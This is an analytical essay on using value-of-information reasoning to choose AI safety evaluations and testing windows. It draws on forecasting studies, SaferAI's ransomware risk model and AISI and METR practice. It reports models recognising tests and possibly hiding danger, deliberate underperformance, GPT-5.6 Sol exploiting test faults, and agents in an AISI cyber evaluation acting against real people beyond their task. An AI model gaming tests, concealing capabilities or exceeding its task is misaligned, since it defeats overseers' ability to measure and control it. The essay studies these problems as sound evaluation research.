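The expected effect is small partly because someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't coherently assign more than a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

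Each group's highest-scoring question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. These people were superforecasters for the sceptics (a median score of 1.15%) and five named alignment researchers for the concerned group (2.43%). No developer can find that out by commissioning an evaluation. The sceptics' other top-five questions were mainly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power or interfere in elections, while the concerned group's were mostly about alignment. The two top fives had no questions in common. Six questions had a median score of zero in both groups, including whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them.

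### Informative answers that change no decision

A crux can score well even if its answer wouldn't change a decision. In the release example, safeguards cost 40 and prevent a loss of 1,000, so the threshold probability is 0.04. The rater in the worked case starts at 0.2 and would move to 0.4 after a yes or 0.114 after a no. All three probabilities are above the threshold, so a developer with these beliefs would add safeguards whatever the answer. The crux therefore has zero decision value, despite its score of 10%.

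If safeguards cost 250 instead, the threshold would be 0.25. Without the answer, the developer would release the model as it stands, at an expected cost of 200. With the answer, the developer would add safeguards after a yes, at a cost of 250, and release the model without them after a no, at an expected cost of 114. This lowers the overall expected cost to 155, so the answer is worth 45. The belief-change score is still 10%, because it doesn't depend on the cost of safeguards.

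The participants' own forecasts show the same gap. If a precaution against AI catastrophe were worth taking only when the probability of catastrophe was above 4%, no answer to any of the questions would persuade a typical sceptic to take it, because the sceptics' median would not exceed 1.5% after any answer. This example simplifies a lot, because no single release decision depends on whether any AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

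The concerned group's top question due by 2030, about alignment researchers changing their minds, would lower the group's median to 6% at best, a large shift but still above the 4% threshold. The median would fall below the threshold, to 2%, only if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution to it. That question ranked only fifth on the group's list, with a score of 1.51%. The group gave it a 5% chance of a yes, which would save 20 (a precaution costing 40, less an expected loss of 20). Its decision value is therefore 1 (5% of 20), while the top question's is zero because no answer to it would bring the median below the threshold.

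The institute's researchers knew about the general problem. In March 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) described forecasting tournaments as "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts" of existential risks.

A good reply to the objection is that the belief-change score needs no utilities, so people can calculate it without agreeing on how bad extinction would be or what a precaution would cost. The score can also serve many decisions at once. One answer might inform a developer, a regulator and a research funder, each with a different threshold for acting, and a larger shift in belief is likely to cross more of those thresholds.

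The mathematics supports this reply. Fix the loss at 1, let t be the threshold, and work out the decision value of the answer at each t. Then

score = ∫ (decision value at t) / (t(1 − t)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

In the worked case, the decision value is zero when t is below 0.114 or above 0.4, and it peaks at 0.06 when t is 0.2. The integral is 0.050, which equals the score calculated earlier. So the score is a weighted total of the answer's value over every possible threshold for taking a precaution against U. At low thresholds, each doubling of the threshold gets about the same weight, so the range from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as the range from 1% to 2%.

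The score is therefore a sensible guide for a forecasting platform or a research funder that doesn't know whose decisions an answer will inform. A developer that knows its threshold shouldn't rely on the score, because most of it may come from thresholds other than its own. It can instead use the same three forecasts to check whether either answer would move the forecast across its threshold.

Another limitation for decisions is that the forecasts use each crux as evidence about the world. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a forecaster might become more worried after learning that a government had passed strict AI regulations, because governments may act only when AI has become alarming, but still think the regulations reduce the risk. A high score therefore doesn't mean that causing or preventing the event would do any good.

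Choosing a precaution requires estimating what it would achieve. McCaslin and colleagues plan a later stage of their process in which forecasters predict which policies would most reduce the risk and what they would cost. The institute's researchers have since moved toward this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025).

### How far to trust the ratings

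Only four to six experts rated each question in the first study, and the shortlist may have left out the questions they would have found most useful. In the first round, five colleagues and collaborators stood in for the experts, and their ratings of the 2030 questions were negatively correlated with the experts' ratings. One question that the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half came second among the 2030 questions when experts rated it.

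Conditional forecasts are hard to make, and participants in the first study often began with answers that contradicted one another. Results also changed when participants had more time. In the second study, the concerned group forecast the METR question twice, with very slightly different wording. A no would have reduced the group's median probability of catastrophe to 12% in the ten-minute version, but only to about 23% in the hour-long one. For a question about escalating disasters, in which AI kills increasing numbers of people, a yes would have raised the median to 37% in the quick version but lowered it to 17% in the more rigorous one, perhaps because participants had more time to consider how governments would respond.

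The wording of a question can also affect scores. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong thought one of the METR question's detailed criteria was much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that sceptics may picture a harmless event that only technically counts as a yes, while worried participants picture an alarming one. The two groups' scores would then partly reflect different readings of the question.

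Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the seven superforecasters in a follow-up survey raised their prior probability of extinction about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The second would have crossed a 4% threshold even though none of the cruxes had been settled.

Most of the cruxes are not due until 2030, and the METR question is due on 31 December that year, so it is too early to check the forecasts as a whole. McCaslin and colleagues note that most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions due within two years, which provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of extinction by 2100.

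Early evidence suggests that forecasters predicted AI progress poorly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, according to Longterm Wiki. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a follow-up from September 2025 showing that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then occurred.

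These mistakes don't show that the sceptics were wrong about extinction, since the median sceptic had said in advance that seeing AI solve novel mathematical problems would not change their estimate of that risk. But if sceptics expect new capabilities too late, they will also underrate questions about dangerous capabilities. For example, a sceptic with the group's median answers on the METR question would give a yes a 1% chance and, after a yes, would put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. The question's score would then be about 1.8% of the maximum. (The published median is 0.90%, because the median answers come from different people.) If the chance of a yes were 5% and the conditional forecasts stayed the same, the score would be about 6.3%. An organisation that used these ratings to choose evaluations could therefore give too little priority to the tests most likely to surprise the sceptics.

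## Quantitative AI risk models and what they would need

Risk modellers ask questions closer to a release decision than the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about catastrophe by 2100. They pick one way an AI model could cause harm, break it into steps and estimate each step, so it is clear where the result of a capability evaluation would enter the calculation.

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has published one of the most complete attempts to model AI risk quantitatively. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

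### From a benchmark score to a dollar figure

Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack, and kept nine scenarios. These range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a national agency stealing missile designs. They split each attack into at most 14 steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. The yearly harm in a scenario is then

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

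The worked example is ransomware. A gang of about ten people gets into the network of a firm with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts its systems and demands payment. The first estimates are for a world where AI gives the gang no useful help.

| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
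| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

An attempt succeeds only if every step does. The gang has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running its code, a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. The most likely values give an estimated harm of about $102 million a year.

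Holding the 6.4% fixed, the low values in the table would give $1.7 million a year and the high values would give $2.4 billion. The inputs are unlikely to all be extreme at once, so a proper 90% range would be narrower. Still, this is a lot of uncertainty for a crime that already happens and that security companies survey every year.

Some of it comes from how the researchers had to build the inputs. They started with an estimate of roughly 700 ransomware groups and assumed that about 200 were gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those targeted firms like these, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups.

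The researchers next added AI, using two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking-contest puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities. They asked security experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI could solve, and to estimate each input for attackers who had that AI. For the ransomware scenario, each expert gave 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for each. A group discussion and a second round followed. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine accepted.

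They had the resources to do this for only one scenario. For all nine, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different security experts.

Finally, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of yearly harm that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

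With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might get in the attackers' way. Their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which cuts off the high values and lowers the average even if nothing about the attack has changed. So part of the apparent fall in risk comes from how the language model expresses uncertainty.

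In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, within 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times the simulated one.

The link to benchmarks does help with how quickly AI findings go out of date. A developer with a new model can enter its scores without convening the experts again, at least until models saturate the benchmark.

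### Adding a decision to the model

All this produces an estimate of harm for a given level of AI capability. *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, distinguishes risk analysis, which describes the probability and severity of bad events, from decision analysis, which describes how the available options would affect them. The SaferAI models are risk analysis. A VOI calculation also needs a list of actions, with the cost of each and its effect on the risk.

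Without these, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* offers two substitutes for finding the most valuable experiments: look for the input whose uncertainty most raises the upper estimate of risk, or the input that experts disagree about most. Neither accounts for what anyone would do with the answer. In the cyber models, the first kind of analysis did little to narrow down the inputs, because Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total harm.

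Adding an action would not require rebuilding the model. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, because people still bypass the safeguards on leading models. They suggest that a later version could include the probability that an attacker gets such access as a multiplier. Safeguards would lower that probability.

Here is how the calculation could go. Take the $102 million baseline and suppose that AI affects only the first step, getting into the network. It is equally likely that AI leaves the chance of success there at 60% or raises it to 90%, which would add $51 million a year to the harm. The developer can add safeguards that cost $15 million a year and prevent four-fifths of any increase. (Everything here except the baseline is invented.)

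| Yearly cost, $ million | AI doesn't help | AI helps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it stands | 0 | 51 | 25.5 |
| Add safeguards | 15 | 25.2 | 20.1 |
| Best action for the true state | 0 | 25.2 | 12.6 |

The EVPPI of this step is 20.1 − 12.6, or $7.5 million a year. The other inputs are still uncertain, but the analyst needs only their averages, because harm is a product and the model treats the inputs as independent. (They probably aren't. If attacks succeed more often, more gangs should want to try.)

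A study could instead count the gangs. If there is a 25% chance of one gang, a 50% chance of ten and a 25% chance of 40, learning the true number is worth about $3.2 million, while learning about the first step is still worth $7.5 million. The developer should add safeguards whether there are ten gangs or 40, so the count matters only if it turns out to be one. An analyst who followed the sensitivity analysis would still study the gangs first, because their number varies 40-fold and accounts for far more of the uncertainty in total harm.

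The effect of the safeguards would be the hardest input to defend, because attackers may find a way round them, or switch to another company's model or to one they can download and modify. If the safeguards prevented 30% of the increase instead of 80%, the $7.5 million would fall to $150,000, and below about 29% it would fall to zero. Costs are easier to defend, since a developer can estimate what it spends on monitoring and how many customers it loses, although it may not want to publish the figures.

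The link between benchmarks and real attacks is almost as weak. Murray and colleagues say that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of their inputs. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, for example. They used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays, partly because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang encrypts data, but they acknowledge that it isn't a good fit.

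A developer would also have to add up the benefits across scenarios, since the same safeguards might stop invoice fraud and sabotage of the power grid. Counting only the benefits against ransomware would make the safeguards look too expensive. Murray and colleagues narrowed their scenarios to make the estimates credible, so their nine models don't cover all cyber risk, let alone all AI risk.

Ransomware is also one of the easier cases to model because it has victims, known payments and a unit of harm that everyone accepts. Loss of control over AI has no baseline without AI. The cyber models don't treat extreme losses separately, so they probably understate the risk wherever rare disasters account for much of the expected harm.

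### Avoiding a price on catastrophe

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) proposes measuring the value of research on global catastrophic risk (GCR) by how much it lowers the cost of reducing that risk. The measure is meant for harms that nobody wants to express in dollars.

Suppose the best option known today costs $100 million and lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000. Research would reveal another option that costs the same and lowers it by 1.5 in 10,000. At the old rate, that reduction would have cost $150 million. A funder could therefore spend up to $50 million on the research and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as before. In general,

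value of research = old cost × (new reduction ÷ old reduction) − new cost,

averaged over what the research might find. The loss from a catastrophe appears nowhere in the formula.

The formula does contain a price, though, because it values every further reduction in risk at $100 million per 1-in-10,000 cut in the probability of catastrophe, which is equivalent to paying $1 trillion to prevent a certain catastrophe. In effect, Barrett replaces a judgment about how bad a catastrophe is with the going rate for preventing one. This is a reasonable way to compare research projects once someone has decided to spend money on the risk, but not a way to decide whether the best option is worth buying at all.

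Barrett also assumes that all catastrophes above some threshold are equally bad, that different catastrophes occur independently, that costs and probabilities are uncorrelated, that probabilities don't change over time, and that there is no budget limit. The first assumption would be awkward for AI because, if catastrophes were defined as in California's SB 53, an accident that killed 51 people would count as much as human extinction. The assumption of constant probabilities doesn't suit a technology that changes every few months.

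His own example shows how much the missing budget limit can matter. It compares a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids with a $1.8 trillion stockpile holding a year's food for everyone on Earth. If the analysis covers only asteroids and comets, tracking is the better buy with a probability of 99.9%, so research would almost never change the choice. Perfect information is nevertheless worth $400 million. If that value comes from the one case in a thousand where the stockpile wins, each such case must be worth about $400 billion, which makes sense only for a funder that could actually pay for the stockpile. (The figures are also rough because the derivation treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, which generally differ.)

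The stockpile would also help people survive a nuclear war. When Barrett adds that risk, the probability that the stockpile is the better buy becomes 80%, and the value of perfect information rises to $2 billion. For an AI safeguard that works against several dangers, the best option and the value of research likewise depend on which dangers the analyst includes.

The method doesn't help with disputed probabilities, because an analyst still has to estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without each option. For AI, that again means estimating the effect of safeguards.

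### Risk thresholds as a substitute for utilities

A published limit on acceptable risk could also spare the analyst from putting a price on a catastrophe. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

Frontier AI developers have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, rather than for the probability or amount of harm. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the safety frameworks of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind specify which capabilities would lead the company to add particular safeguards.

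Capability thresholds make evaluations matter, because a result above the threshold commits the company to act. But as Murray and colleagues point out, a company that never measures risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. The VOI calculation also lacked an estimate of how much safeguards reduce risk.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a report led from Oxford University, treats acceptable risk as unsettled both in planning, when an organisation chooses its criteria, and in evaluation, when it decides whether a risk it has analysed meets them. The report sorts problems across risk management into three kinds: those that lack a scientific consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it. It deliberately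 proposes no solutions. The classification is useful for thresholds because the remedies differ. A company that has agreed to a limit but not applied it needs enforcement, but better enforcement won't help if nobody knows how to estimate the risk the limit refers to.

Even an agreed numerical limit would only partly replace utilities. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards whenever the probability of danger exceeds 4%. This limit implies a loss of 1,000 if the safeguards cost 40, and a loss of 10,000 if they cost 400. An analyst can use the limit to discard tests that could never change the action. But to compare two tests that could each change it, the analyst also needs some idea of how bad it would be to end up on the wrong side of the limit.

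A limit on total harm must also be divided among scenarios before anyone can compare it with a model's output. The SaferAI researchers include this step in their proposed procedure, but they don't say what share one ransomware scenario should get. Even with a generous share, the model might not show whether the scenario exceeds its limit. If the limit for the ransomware example were $1 billion a year, the low values in the table would put the harm far below the limit and the high values would put it well above.

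### What the models can show

Risk scientists call an assessment reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result faithfully represents the world. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging AI assessments on both reliability and validity. Most of the evidence for the SaferAI models concerns reliability.

In one check, the researchers gave an expert reviewer 12 probabilities, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and shows only that he could spot numbers that looked wrong to him. In another check, the simulated experts' estimates changed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when the researchers swapped one benchmark for another that tests similar skills. The researchers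 acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Some outside evidence supports the baseline. The ransomware inputs imply that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransom. If everyone in the estimated 700 groups earned at the same rate, the world total would be about $600 million. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported $813 million for 2024. The two totals are fairly close, but the number of groups is a guess, and the comparison does not test anything about the effect of AI.

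To test that part, the researchers hope to predict the results of uplift studies before the studies are run. Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. The researchers also say one of their models predicts that, once AI saturates BountyBench, ransomware attacks per gang will rise enough for security companies to notice. Such a rise would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI capability, because the AI models available to attackers keep improving while the attacks are being counted.

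Murray and colleagues currently advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the models could help set priorities. That is plausible for comparisons within a model, such as which step of an attack AI helps most. Setting research priorities seems to call for more caution, because their order in the ransomware calculation depended on an action and a cost that the published model doesn't include.

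The models can also show where many estimates rely on the same assumption. All nine cyber models take benchmark scores as given. If evaluators miss some of what an AI can do, or if the AI deliberately underperforms, every scenario understates the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that the probability of this would outweigh every other input if it were included. A developer choosing its next study might therefore learn more by checking whether its evaluations can be trusted than by running another one.

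## How AI developers and government institutes decide in practice

No AI developer or testing institute appears to have said publicly that it chooses its evaluations by value of information (VOI). But some explain their priorities, and their reasons occasionally resemble VOI reasoning.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it focused more on what the model could do than on what it was inclined to do. METR (2026) considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control with current models, and expects inclinations to matter more as capabilities improve. The release example also supports putting capability first, as long as a harmful capability is less likely than a failure of the protections. Once a harmful capability is more likely than such a failure, the example supports the reverse order.

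The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, has looked for ways to avoid wasted test runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) explains that evaluations that draw out a model's real abilities are getting longer and more expensive, while rapid releases leave less time for them. Evaluators often put every question to a model the same number of times. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an AISI tool that stops repeating a question once the estimate is precise or stable enough, and continues where uncertainty is high. In an illustrative evaluation of 200 questions with ten repetitions each, the tool cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and gave equivalent overall conclusions.

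VOI would stop at a different point. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can solve more than half of a set of tasks. If early runs put the success rate somewhere between 5% and 25%, the developer can stop, although the estimate is still vague. If they put it between 48% and 52%, the estimate is precise and the developer still doesn't know what to do. (Pilditch's tool does sample more cautiously when the measured success rate is close to zero, where rare successes matter most, which is a rough allowance for the stakes.)

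### How sensitive a test has to be

A precise test can still miss dangerous models. The evaluation in the release example flags 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of harmless ones, which makes it worth 25.6. We can find how much sensitivity it could lose by writing its sensitivity as s and keeping its specificity at 0.8. Without the test, the developer would add safeguards, so only a result that clears the model can change its choice.

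- With probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, the model is harmless and the test clears it. The developer saves the 40 that safeguards would have cost, which is 30.4 on average.
- With probability 0.05 × (1 − s), the model is dangerous and the test clears it. The developer loses 1,000 instead of 40. The extra 960 comes to 48 × (1 − s) on average.

So

EVSI = 30.4 − 48(1 − s).

This gives 25.6 when the sensitivity s is 0.9 and zero when s is about 0.37 (1 − s = 30.4/48). Below that sensitivity the evaluation has no value, and the developer does better to ignore its result and keep the safeguards.

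This minimum rises with the stakes. If the loss is 5,000 instead of 1,000, the sensitivity has to be above about 0.88.

False alarms are easier to tolerate. With the loss back at 1,000 and the sensitivity at 0.9, the test has some value unless its specificity falls below about 0.13.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would lower the test's sensitivity. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems had weakened. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

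A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anyway, so this doesn't mean the test works only 4% of the time. AISI calls evaluation awareness an important limitation of its own work because models may alter their behaviour, but the size of the effect is mostly unknown. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 contains little or no estimate of how awareness changes what the model does. The closest figure in the assessment is that readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts.

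The release example can at least show how much concealment would matter. Suppose the test flags 90% of dangerous models that behave naturally, but only 20% of those that hide the danger, the same rate as for harmless models. If a share h of dangerous models hide the danger, the test's sensitivity is 0.9 − 0.7h. The test has some value until h reaches about 76%. It would be worth about 11 if h were 43%, and nothing if h were 96%. Neither percentage measures h, because awareness can influence a model's choice without the model hiding anything.

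It may therefore be worth studying the test before using it. Suppose the developer thinks the sensitivity is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2, whether or not the model is dangerous, and running the test costs 10. At the average sensitivity of 0.55, the test is worth 8.8, so the developer wouldn't run it. If the developer first found out which figure was right, it would run the test only if the sensitivity was 0.9, for a net gain of 15.6. Finding out is therefore worth 7.8 on average, even though it reveals nothing about whether the model is dangerous.

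### When a model cheats

METR had a different problem when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same setup, and the estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts.

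| Scoring of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its test suite also has too few hard tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 are designed to take 16 hours or more. Better detection of cheating would help, but AISI still treats the rates it detects as lower bounds after repeatedly refining its monitor. Undetected cheating counts as success and makes a model look more capable than it is. In the release example, that would mostly lower the specificity by adding false alarms, the less damaging of the two errors.

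If a developer had a rule to add safeguards above a time horizon of 50 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would have depended on the scoring method. METR still judged that the model didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that it wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. The failed time horizon measurement seems to have mattered little to that conclusion, so it is a good example of an uncertain input that wasn't worth much more study for that question.

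METR also found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had caught and reported it, but said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. A clean result might then mean that a model had improved or that it had become better at avoiding detection. The same kind of ambiguity gave the red and blue test a negative value for a cautious developer.

### What an informative test costs

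Testers can also miss a dangerous capability by spending too little on a test, because AI agents generally do better when they can process more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon on cyber tasks, this time at an 80% success rate, from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

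MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted AISI's warning, on 3 July 2026, that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." In the release example, a test too small to have a sensitivity above 0.37 would be a waste of money at any price. The first part of a testing budget may therefore buy nothing useful, and an organisation that spreads its money thinly over many tests could get many results that have no value for its decision.

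AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. It is also trying to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. A particular decision might need a smaller budget. If a model already exceeds the developer's danger threshold at 10 million tokens, the developer doesn't need to test it at 100 million before adding safeguards. A larger budget matters most when a model stays below the threshold in a short test but might exceed it in a longer one.

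More computing doesn't improve scores on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, as in programming or hacking.

### Test engineers and decision analysts

Money doesn't look like the main obstacle to VOI at AISI. As of mid-2026, AISI had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. The median modelling group in the COVID-19 project on reopening workplaces spent 64 working hours, which is less than two weeks for one person. AISI could presumably spare the staff time for a first decision model, even if modelling an AI decision took considerably longer.

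AISI's capacity to run tests is more fragile. During a cyber evaluation, AI agents acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after reporting the incident in August 2026. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation activity only around the start of October, after several teams had worked on security. A VOI analysis of a test should account for the harm the test might do and the other tests that staff can't run as a result.

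Test engineers build tasks, run agents on them and check the results for cheating. A decision analyst would list what a developer might do in response to each result, and the benefits and drawbacks of each option. AISI describes its technical staff and its policy, operations and strategy teams, but mentions no decision analysts. It clearly has people who can do the mathematics, since Pilditch's tool uses Bayesian statistics. A harder problem may be that AISI advises on release decisions but doesn't make them, so an analyst there would need the developer to supply the options and their drawbacks.

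AI systems can now do some of the analyst's work. On questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question more than the ten best bots, a statistical tie. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

A forecaster's good record on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence that they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. But an EVSI calculation also requires the probability that the test will flag the model, and evaluators learn within weeks whether it did. AI forecasters could build a record on this kind of question by predicting many test results. They could also draft decision models and rerun them with different inputs, while people chose the options and decided how much each loss mattered.

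The AI-simulated experts in SaferAI's ransomware model gave much lower estimates than the human experts for some inputs, and a developer might hesitate to let an AI model assess the danger of its own successor. Still, AI seems likely to ease the shortage of people who can build and run a decision model before it eases the disagreement over its inputs.

### How long testers get

Developers and testers have disclosed how long outsiders could examine some models before release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these periods. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it.

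| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. Only METR's work on GPT-5 comes near that in the list. The list can't show an industry average or a trend, because many developers never disclose how long outside testers had, and the testers were doing different jobs.

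At least one assessment did not happen because the testing period was short. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments would have taken significant time to develop.

Government testers sometimes get no access to a model before its release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The release came during AISI's pause in high-risk cyber testing, though that may not be the reason. AISI did test the next model, Mythos 5.2, before its release. Pre-release access is often voluntary, as is the 30-day US review window of June 2026, so testers can't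 count on it.

Other releases have waited much longer. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions that Anthropic had so far voluntarily kept one Claude Mythos model from the public for four months, several times longer than any test in the table would take. The windows in the table are short largely because developers choose a release date and fit the testing in before it. A developer that expected a test to be worth the delay could move the date.

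The release date may also be the wrong deadline. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks could arise while a developer is using the model internally, long before release. Even a perfect test of the finished model has no VOI for a decision about internal use that the developer made months earlier. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, reports that the company has begun working with such evaluators. Because they could start testing early versions, this could lengthen the decision window without delaying anything.

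### A fixed wait before internal use

A more direct remedy is to make the developer wait. The LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a short digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models, such as those involving long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to appear.

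The rule would apply to model families that had become substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. An auditor could allow early use of a particular version in an emergency. The developer could keep training during the wait. annawang considered blocking training too, but thought this would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

Amodei has proposed a similar wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model for its own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind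 the new one.

A fixed wait is cruder than VOI. A developer whose prior is too low or too high for the test to matter would still have to wait for an answer that couldn't change its choice. Exempting models that aren't much more capable than their predecessors would remove some of these cases. Longer waits also have diminishing returns. If the information from a test grows with the square root of its length, 60 days provide about twice as much as 14 days, at 3.4 times the delay in Gould and Bostock's model. (Amodei wants to slow AI development anyway, so for him the delay isn't simply a cost.)

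The rule does make the remaining calculation easier. Without it, an analyst has to subtract the cost of holding back the model from the value of every test, and that cost is hard to estimate and easy for a developer to exaggerate. Under the rule, the developer has to wait 60 days anyway, so a test that finishes in that time adds no delay. The analyst only has to compare the test's value with the cost of running it.

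### Findings that arrive late or not at all

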